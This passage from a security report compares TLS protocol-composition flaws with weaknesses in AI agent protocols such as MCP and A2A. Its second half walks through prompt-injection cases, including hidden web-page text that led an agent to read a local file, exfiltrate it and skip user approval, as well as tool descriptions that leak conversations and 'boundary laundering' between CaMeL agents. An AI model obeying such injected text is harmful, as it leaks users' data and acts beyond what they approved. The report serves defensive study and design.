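Under OpenSSH's repair, called strict KEX, each side ends the connection if it receives an unnecessary message during the first key exchange, and both reset their counters whenever they switch to new keys. Both sides must support the repair. They announce support in messages that the server's signature covers, so an attacker can't remove the announcement. By February 2024, 28 of the 33 software makers that the researchers had contacted had released the repair, and a scan that January found more than 3.4 million patched servers. The repair forbids the unsigned messages rather than adding them to the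 signature. Miller concludes more broadly that protocols should authenticate every handshake message, as TLS 1.3 does.

### Binding a token to the client's key

Anyone who steals a user's login cookie or a similar token can normally use it from another computer. Binding the token to one TLS connection would prevent this, but the user would have to log in again for every new connection. Engineers have therefore bound tokens to a key that the client keeps.

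*Token Binding over HTTP* (Popov, Nyström and colleagues, 2015) proposed this for browsers. The browser creates a key pair for each website, and the server records the public key in the cookie. On each new connection, the browser uses the private key to sign a value that identifies the connection. A thief who has only the cookie can't produce this signature. The draft used *tls-unique* as the value, so it required the extended master secret.

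OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program access a user's data in another, offers two related methods. With certificate-bound tokens, standardised in 2020, the login server writes a hash of the client's TLS certificate into the token. The server that receives the token checks that the client used the same certificate in the handshake. With DPoP, standardised in 2023, the client instead signs a short proof for each request:

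```
Token:    user Alice, hash of the client's public key      signed by the login server
Proof:    POST, https://bank.example/pay, time,
          one-time number, hash of the token               signed by the client
```

If Alice's program sends a request to the attacker's site, its DPoP proof contains that site's address, so the bank rejects the proof if the attacker forwards it. But the proof doesn't identify the TLS connection, so an attacker who obtains a false certificate for bank.example can receive Alice's request and forward it to the bank with its proof. The attacker could also change the recipient of a payment, because the proof doesn't cover the contents of the request. Certificate-bound tokens prevent this relay because the client signs the handshake, which includes the server's certificate. However, they require every client to have a certificate and every proxy to pass on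 information about it, whereas programmers can add DPoP without changing TLS.

### When the binding is optional

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, made channel binding optional in its UAF login standard to make adoption easier. In UAF, a server sends a challenge, and a device such as a phone signs it after checking the user's fingerprint or PIN. Golaszewski, Sherman and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional*, used an automated tool to test whether an attacker could pass a server's challenge to another user and return the signed answer:

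| What UAF binds the login to | TLS 1.2 with RSA | TLS 1.2 with Diffie-Hellman | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A key created by the client | Fails | Fails | Not modelled |
| The server's certificate | Fails | Secure | Not modelled |
| *tls-exporter* | Not modelled | Not modelled | Secure |

The choice of binding matters because a key created by the client can protect a stolen token but doesn't assure the server that the client signed the challenge for this connection. The failures with RSA are less alarming because the attacker must learn or guess the client's premaster secret. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend adding *tls-exporter* to UAF, which did not yet support it.

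The researchers carried out the attack on eBay's open-source UAF server, assuming that the attacker controlled a subdomain of the real server's address. The FIDO Alliance had certified the server even though the software didn't use channel binding. The researchers reported the problem in August 2023 but received no answer, and eBay appears to have abandoned the software. FIDO's website listed 508 certified UAF implementations in September 2025, but the researchers don't say how many use channel binding.

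An earlier analysis, from 2021, included channel binding but assumed that it was perfect, with a unique value for every TLS channel. None of UAF's official options provides such a value.

UAF also lets a server continue when it can't verify a binding. One reason is that many companies use proxies that end the TLS connection before it reaches the login server. The client then binds its login to the connection with the proxy, and the server sees a mismatch. Bhargavan, Boureanu and colleagues write in *A Formal Treatment of Accountable Proxying over TLS* that much of today's internet traffic passes through active proxies. The server can't tell an unknown proxy from an attacker relaying the login. Golaszewski and colleagues therefore warn that an operator who accepts mismatches to allow proxies gives up the protection. A company that runs its own proxy can use the certificate hash or have the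 proxy pass on the connection's value.

### Browsers and infected computers

Websites can't use a TLS-level binding unless browsers support it. Token Binding failed for this reason. Google removed support for it from Chrome in 2018, the same year the IETF published the finished standards, and most websites still rely on ordinary cookies. In 2024, Google announced a more limited replacement called Device Bound Session Credentials. With it, the browser regularly proves that it still has a key stored on the device and receives a new short-lived cookie. This leaves TLS unchanged, but a stolen cookie remains usable until it expires.

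None of these methods protects a user whose computer is already infected. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that malware on the client can still use a bound token, because it can make the browser or operating system produce the required signatures. They recommend keeping the private key in hardware it can't be copied from. The attacker can then use the key only through the infected computer, and loses access when the owner removes the malware or switches the machine off.

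## Which unstated assumptions do AI agent pipelines make?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending a message. In an agent pipeline, several agents read data, call tools and pass work to each other, often across companies. They share logins, stored state and data, just as the servers in the earlier attacks shared keys and certificates. Each part of the pipeline relies on assumptions about the others.

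### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The agent's main program, called the host, connects to one or more MCP servers. Each server lists its tools by name, with a plain-language description of each. The host adds these descriptions to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. When the model calls a tool, the host sends the request to the server that provides it and adds the result to the context.

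The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from 28 July 2026. It removed the opening handshake and the session identifier, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries everything a server needs to interpret it, so any of an operator's machines can answer it. Developers download the main MCP software kits almost half a billion times a month.

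Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the stable version that appeared in March 2026. An agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills, its address and the login methods it accepts. A second agent, the client, reads the card and sends a message. The first agent then opens a task and eventually returns a result. The client never sees the first agent's model, tools or memory. Many agents receive work through A2A and carry it out with MCP tools.

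### Who wrote the text in a context?

In the 2009 pizza attack, the web server assumed that Alice had sent everything on the connection, although the attacker had written the beginning. An A2A agent can make the same mistake with a conversation. A2A lets an agent group related tasks under a context identifier, so that it remembers earlier messages. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, describe how an attacker can exploit this:

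1. Alice's agent gives a remote agent several tasks, and the remote agent stores their conversation under the identifier X.
2. The attacker has an ordinary account with the same remote agent and has learned X. The attacker sends a message that names context X but no task.
3. The remote agent checks only that the context and the task belong together. Since the message names no task, the check passes and the agent opens a new task in Alice's context.
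4. The remote agent uses Alice's earlier messages to answer the attacker. It also stores the attacker's message in the history that it will use for Alice's next task.

The attacker in the pizza example could write only the start of a request and couldn't read the reply. The attacker here can read, write and come back later, but first has to find out X.

The A2A specification requires agents to check who may access a task but not who may access a context, though programmers can add that check themselves. Lotfi and colleagues analysed the specification rather than working products, so nobody knows how many agents are exposed. They reported the problem to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on a fix.

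A single user's context can also mix text from different people. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) discusses a case that Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published in August 2025. Cursor, a programming agent, was connected through MCP to Jira, which software teams use to track their work. Instructions planted in Jira data could take control of the agent. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read.

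A host can label each piece of text with its source, but the model still receives all the text as one sequence and may follow an instruction from any part of it. When the model reads text from a ticket, the host has no equivalent of the 12-byte value that a server supporting RFC 5746 compares to reject a spliced connection.

### Tokens and identifiers used in the wrong place

MCP servers often use OAuth to act on a user's behalf. The user approves access at a login server, which sends a short-lived code to the program that asked for it. The program exchanges this code for a token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes several ways a code, token or identifier can serve the wrong party.

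One is the confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it for someone else. Suppose that an MCP server acts as a proxy between many agent programs and a file storage service. The storage service knows the proxy as a single OAuth client, whichever program is using it:

1. Alice connects her agent to her files through the proxy. The storage service asks for her approval and sets a cookie to remember that she has approved the proxy.
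2. The attacker registers a new agent program with the proxy and gives an address of the attacker's own for receiving codes.
3. The attacker sends Alice a link that starts a login for this program. When she clicks it, the storage service finds the cookie and doesn't ask again.
4. The proxy sends its own login code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and uses the proxy to reach Alice's files.

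The storage service correctly treated the proxy as approved by Alice, but it couldn't identify which program the proxy was acting for. MCP's guidance therefore requires the proxy to get Alice's separate approval for each program before sending her to the storage service. The July 2026 version also deprecates the automatic registration that the attacker used in step 2, though proxies may keep supporting it for now.

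In token passthrough, an MCP server accepts a token issued by a login server for another service and forwards it to a third service. Someone who obtains a token from one service can then use it at another, and the requests may be logged under the wrong program. The closest TLS case is the session-ticket attack, in which a user presented a ticket from a company's public site to its internal site. OAuth tokens can name their intended recipient, and MCP forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for other recipients.

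In earlier versions of MCP, a server could assign a session identifier, and an attacker who obtained it might hijack the session. The current version has no sessions, but many servers still need to remember something between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Such a server now gives the model an identifier called a state handle, which the model returns as an ordinary argument in later requests. If the server doesn't check who owns the handle, anyone who learns or guesses it can use the cart.

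So the July 2026 version moved this problem from the protocol to the application. The guidance now calls it state handle hijacking and recommends storing each handle with its user's identity. MCP's developers consider it an advantage that the model can see the handle, but injected instructions can tell the model to reveal it.

### Account takeover through linked apps

Some platforms let users link accounts at many services, so that one program can use them all. *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, a study of such platforms, found that they did not always keep track of which app an OAuth login was for. A malicious app could therefore gain access to a user's account with another app.

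OAuth's designers expected programs to register with login servers that everyone trusted. On the platforms in *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, each app has its own login server, and some of those servers may belong to attackers.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*, found related faults in services that hold tokens for AI agents. One was Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which received the codes for all its customers and all their linked services at a single address:

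1. The attacker becomes an AgentCore customer and adds a custom service, whose login page forwards visitors to Dropbox.
2. Alice follows a link to this login page and arrives at Dropbox, which sends a code for her account to AgentCore's shared address.
3. AgentCore takes the code to be for the attacker's service and passes it on to that service.

Amazon repaired this by giving each linked service its own address and checking that codes arrive at the right one.

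In another attack, the attacker starts linking Dropbox to their own account on an agent application, then sends Alice the link to finish the process. If she has approved the application before, she may not see a consent screen before her Dropbox is linked to the attacker's account. As in the 2009 attack, the attacker begins an exchange that Alice completes, and the server treats the two as one person. PKCE, an OAuth safeguard that ties the request for a code to the later request for a token, doesn't detect this because both requests belong to the same run. The application has to check that the user who finishes the process is the one who started it.

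Luo and colleagues found 40 vendors vulnerable to this second attack. Eight providers of agent infrastructure also failed to keep their customers' logins apart. The July 2026 version of MCP closes a similar gap by requiring clients to check which login server issued a code before redeeming it.

Longer chains of agents add a further problem, because each A2A agent knows only the identity of its immediate caller. Suppose Alice's request passes from agent A to agent B and then to agent C, which needs her permission to use another service. C's request for permission travels back through B and A, so to Alice it appears to come from A. Lotfi and colleagues point out that an attacker who runs B can keep and reuse the credentials that Alice sends down the chain. Even if all three connections are secure, Alice and C cannot learn from them who is at the other end of the chain.

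### Tool descriptions and agent cards

Hosts keep their connections to different MCP servers separate so that one server can't read another's messages. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) shows that a malicious server can get around this by putting instructions into a tool description, which the host adds to the model's context before anyone has used the tool. The model may then follow those instructions using other servers' tools. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the tool description contained trigger phrases that caused the model to send the user's conversation to the attacker.

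Agent cards have a similar weakness, since each agent writes its own list of skills. A malicious agent could advertise tax advice, collect a company's confidential accounts and return invented figures. Lotfi and colleagues note that this would not break any A2A rules. Version 1.0 lets agents sign their cards, but a signature shows only who published the card, and only if the client has reason to trust the key. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the signature can include the web address where clients find the key, so an attacker could supply their own address.

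In the triple handshake attack, a genuine signature also covered misleading content, in that case a modulus that wasn't prime. Alice's browser could have calculated whether the modulus was prime. A client can't calculate whether an agent is competent at tax law, so it must try the agent out or rely on someone who has.

Names can mislead as well. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, set up a payment assistant with two MCP servers, one from an approved payment company and one from an attacker. Both offered a tool with the same name. The researchers ran each setting 100 times:

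| How the client chose between the tools | Payments sent to the attacker's server |
|---|---|
| First in the list, approved server listed first | 0 |
| First in the list, attacker's server listed first | 100 |
| Best-matching description, approved server's better | 0 |
| Best-matching description, attacker's better | 100 |
| Identical descriptions, random choice | 52 |

The client followed fixed rules, so these results come almost directly from the setup and don't measure how often real products choose the wrong server. They show what happens when a client relies on names and descriptions, which MCP doesn't cryptographically tie to a provider. TLS clients had a similar problem in virtual-host confusion, where one certificate was valid for two websites.

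### How two servers leaked a local file

The clearest example of data turning into an instruction comes from Snyk Labs' *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025). The researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers. Anthropic's Fetch server retrieves web pages, and a community-built server called markdownify-mcp converts web pages and local files to Markdown, a simple text format. The attack ran as follows:

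1. The user asked the agent to fetch a web page, which the attacker controlled.
2. The Fetch server returned the page, including instructions that a human visitor would not see. The host added all of it to the model's context.
3. The model followed the hidden instructions and asked the Markdown server to convert a file on the local machine. The server returned the file's contents.
4. The model asked the Fetch server for another address on the attacker's site, with the file's contents attached to the address. The attacker's site received them as part of an ordinary page request.

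The hidden text also included an instruction not to ask the user for approval. The user had requested one web page, and the agent made two more tool calls without confirmation.

The attack used one server to read the file and the other to send it out. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the case in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* to show what can go wrong when an agent combines "two correctly functioning servers". They argue that no server is responsible for the rule that a web page must not cause the agent to read a file and send it out.

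That description is only partly accurate. The Markdown server would read any file its process could open, including private login keys, and fetch any web address it was given, so the model could probably have used it for both steps. Snyk Labs reported both faults as vulnerabilities in May 2025 and wrote the fixes, which the project accepted the next day. The fixes limit the damage, but a server restricted to one folder can still leak the documents in it in the same way. Snyk Labs used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be better at ignoring such instructions.

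The closest TLS counterpart is ALPACA, in which a file server read parts of a web request as commands. But the ClientHello specified the right protocol, whereas nothing in an MCP tool result lets the model reliably recognize the text as only data.

### Where the comparison with TLS breaks down

A file server that receives the same web request twice will execute the same lines of it both times. Its programmers can find the rule that allowed this, change it and confirm that the attack now fails. Whether a language model follows a hidden instruction may vary between runs and with the wording. Even if a thousand hidden instructions fail in testing, the next one might succeed. The theorem about RFC 5746 could limit an attacker's chances to those of breaking a PRF, but nobody has a comparable assumption about how a model responds to text.

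Testing is also harder because the model decides which tools to combine. Invariant Labs (2025) argues that a security analysis must therefore consider every possible combination. There are 1,024 combinations for an agent with 10 tools and more than a million for one with 20, without counting the order in which the model uses them.

However, much of an agent pipeline is ordinary software. Code that checks a token's recipient or a handle's owner gives the same answer every time, so the lessons from TLS apply to it directly. Developers can also put fixed rules around a model. Willison, in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes one in Anthropic's Claude, whose web tool opens only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned. This stops the model from sending data to an address an attacker made up, whatever the model decides, although Ayush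 Paul found a gap in the design.

Another difference is that most agent components were never proved secure. Lotfi and colleagues found almost no systematic security research on A2A before their own, and Anbiaee and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had published a fully formal threat model for MCP. OAuth is an exception, because researchers had formally proved security properties of it. Luo and colleagues write that account linking extends OAuth beyond its original client-server model. The account-linking attacks are therefore the closest match to the TLS cases.

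A proof would also need a precise goal, such as "no one else learns the key". "The model obeys only the user" is harder to define, because users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, like a software installation guide.

Finally, prompt injection doesn't require composition. A web page can tell a model to write a flattering summary, and the model may comply even if it has no tools and no connection to any other service. A failure counts as a composition failure here only if the harm depends on combining components, or several runs of one protocol, that would be safe apart:

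| Case | Composition failure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A2A context injection, state handle hijacking | Yes | Different users' runs share stored state |
| Confused deputy, account takeover through linked apps | Yes | Logins that are valid separately get mixed up |
| Token passthrough | Yes | One service accepts another's token, which also breaks MCP's rules |
| Two tools with the same name | Yes | The approved tool is safe until the attacker's is installed beside it |
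| Snyk Labs' two servers | Partly | The attack used two servers, but the Markdown server's own flaws could probably have allowed it alone |
| Malicious tool description | Partly | One server can mislead the model, but may need another's tools to do harm |
| False claims on an agent card | No | One dishonest agent is enough |
| Web page that distorts its own summary | No | Only one model is involved |

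Invariant Labs also describes an attack on GitHub's MCP server that is harder to classify. A stranger hid instructions in a public issue, which is a message about a software project, and an agent that read the issue leaked data from a private repository. Only one server was involved, and it gave the agent access to both strangers' messages and private files. The attack would also have worked if the messages and files had come from separate servers.

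## What happens when agent protocols are tested together, and which defences carry over?

Researchers found most of these agent attacks one at a time, by studying a single product or protocol. In June 2026, Zheng and colleagues published a more systematic search. Their framework, AgentThread, turns the written specifications of agent protocols into formal models, joins the models in pairs and checks each pair for sequences of steps that end in an unsafe state.

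The analysis covered five protocols: MCP; A2A; the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which gives agents verifiable identities; the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), another standard for messages between agents; and the Agent Client Protocol (ACP-Client), which connects code editors to programming agents.

### From a specification to a counterexample

AgentThread works in four steps:

1. People collect the official documents. Software then extracts the sentences that set rules and records whether each rule is mandatory, recommended or optional.
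2. A compiler turns these records into a model in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and permitted steps. The model includes steps for an attacker, who can plant instructions in tool output, exaggerate an agent's abilities or pass on more authority than they received.
3. A model checker tries every sequence of steps up to a limit of 12 operations. If a sequence reaches a forbidden state, the checker returns it as a counterexample.
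4. Where possible, the researchers replay the counterexample against the protocol's official software kit.

The researchers first ran 11 checks on each of five protocols separately, 55 in all. Ten did not apply, ten passed and 35 failed, and tests on real software confirmed 12 of the failures. A failed check does not always mean that a protocol's own rules were broken. MCP requires servers to sanitise tool output, but its official software kit did not, and five test injections passed through unchanged. By contrast, A2A has no rule about how much authority one agent may delegate to another, and the researchers counted the lack of one as a failure.

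To combine two protocols, they added a bridge and listed what it may read, write or use. They then defined 43 security obligations across eight pairs and found counterexamples to 30 of them:

| Pair | Obligations | Counterexamples | Typical failure | Tests of the pair on real software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | Tool output leads to excess authority | None |
| Two chained MCP servers | 7 | 5 | Injected text passes from server to server | Four tests |
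| MCP and ACP-Client | 6 | 4 | Injected text leads to actions on the user's computer | One test and four source-code checks |
| A2A and ACP | 5 | 3 | The two sides have different rules on authority | None |
| MCP and ACP | 4 | 3 | An action avoids a consent step | None |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified identity does not make content safe | None |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified identity does not limit delegation | None |
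| Two linked A2A systems | 4 | 2 | Delegated authority grows at the boundary | None |

### How tool output becomes authority

The researchers' main example joins MCP to A2A. To make it concrete, suppose that Alice's company has a coordinating agent that reads suppliers' web pages through an MCP tool and delegates work through A2A. One of its helpers may search for flights but not pay for them. The trace then runs as follows:

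1. An attacker plants an instruction on a supplier's page. The MCP server returns the page without sanitising it.
2. The coordinating agent, which acts as the bridge, takes the text into its working state.
3. Under the influence of the text, the coordinating agent gives the flight helper the right to make payments. No A2A rule forbids this.
4. Neither protocol's log shows the whole chain, because the bridge is outside both.

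This violates a simple condition:

```
rights an agent now holds  ⊆  rights in its original grant
```

AgentThread's protocol models do not include a language model. The checker assumes that the attacker's text can corrupt the bridge, then explores what can happen next. The trace therefore shows that neither protocol would prevent the excess authority, but it does not measure how often a real language model would follow the attacker's text.

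### What the 30 counterexamples mean

The count of 30 failures among 43 obligations depends on which obligations the researchers chose. An earlier report on this work, *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), described five combined models with counterexamples to 20 of 21 properties. The later study included 12 positive controls, which check, for example, that a bridge does not invent a login. If all 12 passed, as positive controls should, then 30 of the other 31 obligations failed. The figure of 30 out of 43 does not estimate how many real systems are vulnerable, and Zheng and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

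The models are also small. Those in *AgentRFC* had two or three agents and two capabilities. A counterexample in a small model is still valid, but a property that holds there may fail in a larger system. For six of the eight pairs, *AgentRFC* had no real bridge to test. It also analysed the November 2025 version of MCP, which the July 2026 revision has replaced.

The biggest difference from the TLS cases is that none of the five protocols passed all its own checks, so the study gives little evidence about combining parts that are secure alone. Both faults in the MCP-to-A2A trace were already visible separately. MCP's software did not sanitise tool output, and the model of A2A alone had a counterexample in which an agent passed on more authority than it had received. Limiting delegation in A2A would block this trace without any change to the bridge.

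### A2ABreak: attacks that follow every rule

Lotfi and colleagues examined A2A alone, in more depth. Their system, A2ABreak (September 2026), used language models to extract 929 statements from version 1.0 of the specification, 283 of which described states or the changes between them. The system then merged duplicates to produce a model with 37 states and 76 transitions.

The analysis assumes that every party, including the attacker, follows all the rules and switches on every optional protection, so any attack that still works must come from something missing in the specification.

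Five runs produced 17 candidate attacks, and an automated review rejected one. Three of the researchers examined the other 16. They confirmed 11, discarded four that existing rules already prevent and found one duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 73.3% (11 of 15). The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real flaws found. At that precision, the score is possible only if the system found every real flaw. The researchers reviewed only the system's own candidates, so they could not know what it had missed.

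Building the model first made a difference. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine attacks when given only the specification, and all nine failed the same review. A complete run of A2ABreak cost about $41.

The 11 confirmed flaws include the context injection and lost identity described earlier, as well as agents that delegate to one another in a circle and wait forever. Most of the flaws arise when multiple runs of A2A are combined. Lotfi and colleagues left the combination of A2A with MCP to later work.

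### What a model sends across the bridge

*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) tested what four models from mid-2026 do when they read data through one protocol and can send it through the other. Neither of the two projects above measured this in real models.

In each trial, the model received an invented customer record from a local MCP tool and could then either send a message to a remote A2A agent or stop. Its instructions forbade sending confidential or sensitive content without explicit authorisation. Each of the ten records had three versions, identical except that one began with a label marking it confidential, one began with a label marking it public and fine to share, and one had no label. Each version was run four times on each of four models, for a total of 480 trials. A trial counted as a leak if the message contained,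 word for word, any of six values from the record, such as the customer's name.

| Model | Leaks with confidential label | Leaks with no label | Leaks with public label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

The confidential label may well help, but this study can't show it, because the models rarely sent unlabelled data either. The public label made a large difference for Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because it led the model to send a message at all. Calling these cases leaks is debatable, since the label gave permission to share. The security concern is that anyone who can write the label can influence what some models send.

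The experiment had no attacker and no comparison with a destination outside A2A, so it doesn't show that combining the two protocols caused the leaks. It also missed any information that a model paraphrased. In a related test, a remote agent falsely claimed that someone had already approved an action. No model requested a tool that would change anything, but none did in the control trials either, so Mahapatra does not count this as evidence that the models resist such claims.

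### Tokens restricted to one audience

The defence closest to existing cryptographic practice is a token that names the one service allowed to accept it, which corresponds to the strict name checks that stop virtual-host confusion. For chains of A2A agents, Lotfi and colleagues propose adding a signed record of who started the request and which agents have passed it on. They also propose binding credentials to a key held by the agent that may use them, for example through DPoP. An agent in the middle could then neither hide the origin of a request nor reuse the credentials it forwards.

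The evidence comes from a small formal model. The model checker found a counterexample with A2A's existing protections but none with the signed record. Nobody has yet tested the repair in A2A's official software kits.

The main difficulty is coordination, because the protection works only if every agent and service in the chain enforces it. Login servers would also have to issue a separate token for each service, where one broad token might have been enough before.

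Ordinary code checks the token, so this defence does not depend on how a model interprets text. But it protects only against use of the token by the wrong party or at the wrong service. If Alice's agent holds a valid token for her email and text on a web page causes the model to send a message, the email server still receives a valid token from the correct agent.

### Delegation that can only narrow

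An agent that passes on work can also pass on a smaller set of rights than its own. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, build this into a chain of signed credentials. An agent's developer declares the most it may ever do, and its operator selects a subset. A central registry checks the subset and signs it. When two agents work together, their session gets only the rights that both have, and the responding agent's own policy can reduce these further:

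```
Developer of agent A declares:      read calendar, read files, send email
Operator selects, registry signs:   read calendar, send email
Agent B's signed rights:            read files, send email
Session between A and B:            send email
```

An agent can also create a child agent with some of its own rights. The child's credential expires no later than the parent's, and revoking the parent's credential revokes the child's too. The cryptographic counterpart is a certificate chain, in which a root authority signs the certificates of intermediate authorities. InterSAGE's registry acts as the root.

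The chain would block the last step of the MCP-to-A2A trace, because the flight helper's credential would not cover payments and nobody could add that permission without forging a signature. So far this claim rests only on the design, as Zou and colleagues leave formal proofs, performance tests and attack simulations to later papers.

They acknowledge that the registry brings the familiar problems of certificate authorities. It must always be available, and a theft of its key would be catastrophic. Agents also have little reason to join until many others have. Read literally, the rule for sessions also prevents a coordinating agent from asking a specialist to do anything the coordinator may not do itself. The coordinator would therefore need every right that any of its specialists uses, which would make it a more valuable target.

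Zou and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where a prompt injection makes an agent misuse rights it legitimately has. The leak Snyk Labs demonstrated was such a case, because the agent was allowed to read files and fetch web pages.

### Provenance labels on text

Spotlighting, one way of labelling text by source, marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it more easily. Its counterpart in cryptography is the protocol tag.

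Developers can easily add labels to an existing pipeline. But a protocol tag works because the recipient's software rejects any message with the wrong tag, whereas a model can recognise text as untrusted and still follow an instruction in it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that such defences rely on the model's learned behaviour and offer no firm guarantee. Mahapatra's results are consistent with this, because the same label had very different effects on different models.

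Labels are more reliable when ordinary software acts on them. A program can refuse to send any value that came from a private file, whatever the model outputs. To do this, it has to track each value's source, which is difficult once a model has combined the values into one answer.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, solves this by using two models and a program between them:

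1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables. The planning model never sees their contents.
3. If the program needs someone to read the text, for example to summarise it, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools.
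4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it applies a policy that allows or refuses the call, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.

In the Snyk case, the program would have fetched the page and presented its contents. Hidden instructions could have distorted a summary but could not have added a step that reads a local file.

The planning model can't follow instructions in a web page that it never receives. The cryptographic counterpart is deriving keys with labels, which protects a message even if the recipient doesn't check for a tag.

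*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether this protection survives when several CaMeL agents work together, and found that it doesn't. They built a coordinating agent with two helpers, one for a database and one for notifications. The user asked for a summary of job applicants and wanted it sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker had put an instruction into the database to email the data to an outside address:

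1. The database agent returned the records. Its planning model never saw them, so the attack had no effect on its program.
2. The coordinating agent had the records summarised by its second model, with the attacker's instruction still included. Its own program did not change either.
3. The coordinating agent's program inserted the summary into a message to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planning model read the attacker's instruction and added a step that emailed the data.

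Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They also prove that in any hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will carry that data into an agent's instructions. The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary combinations of tool calls. Unlike AgentThread's counterexamples, this failure involves parts that each met a precise security definition on its own, so it is much closer to the TLS cases.

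Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives every message between agents two separate fields:

```
CaMeL:         notify("Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
Multi-CaMeL:   notify("Send the attached text to Julie on Slack.", data = summary)
```

The instruction is the only input to the receiving agent's planning model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and each value keeps its record of origin when it moves to another agent.

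The researchers tested five models on 949 attacks each, using a version of AgentDojo with several agents:

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
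| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The difference between the last two columns comes from about nine attacks out of 4,745, all boundary laundering. The case for multi-CaMeL therefore depends more on the proof than on these numbers. The newest models resisted nearly every attack without help, but the test used a fixed set. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model.

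CaMeL makes agents less useful because the planning model must write its program before it sees any data and can't add a step later. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. If better models continue to write better programs, these losses should shrink further.

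Some gaps remain. If the planning model writes a program with several branches, untrusted data can still decide which one runs. The current interpreter misses some indirect dependencies between values, so it may not detect that untrusted data has influenced an instruction. The second model still reads the attacker's text, so it may return a false summary with an accurate label.

The guarantee also covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each one takes instructions from a single parent. Many A2A agents are peers that belong to different companies and hide how they work. A client cannot check that a remote agent keeps instructions and data apart after receiving them.

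### A named owner for each bridge

The IETF was responsible for TLS, so it could repair the renegotiation flaw, but often no one is responsible for an agent bridge. Zheng and colleagues checked who was responsible for each security control in four of the protocols and found 32 gaps. In 18 of these, the specification assigned the responsibility to someone, but the official software offered no way to carry it out. No protocol made anyone responsible for what happens at a bridge.

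This also affects how people report faults. A researcher who finds a flaw in one server can tell its maintainers, but if each server behaves as intended and the harm comes from combining them, each maintainer can reasonably reply that the problem is elsewhere.

An owner could start with a list like the one in AgentThread's models, which states exactly what a bridge may read, write and pass on. Ordinary software can enforce such a list and log every transfer. The evidence for this defence is indirect, since the study shows that owners are missing but not that systems with owners have fewer failures. The owner would have to review the list whenever either protocol changes, and MCP has changed substantially within the past year.

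Even a well-run bridge has to let some text through to be useful. Its owner can stop a web page from granting new rights, but can't reliably tell whether a model on the other side will treat a permitted sentence as information or as an instruction. A company that runs all its agents itself can reduce that risk by using multi-CaMeL throughout. When the next agent belongs to someone else, the bridge's owner can limit only the text and rights sent to it.
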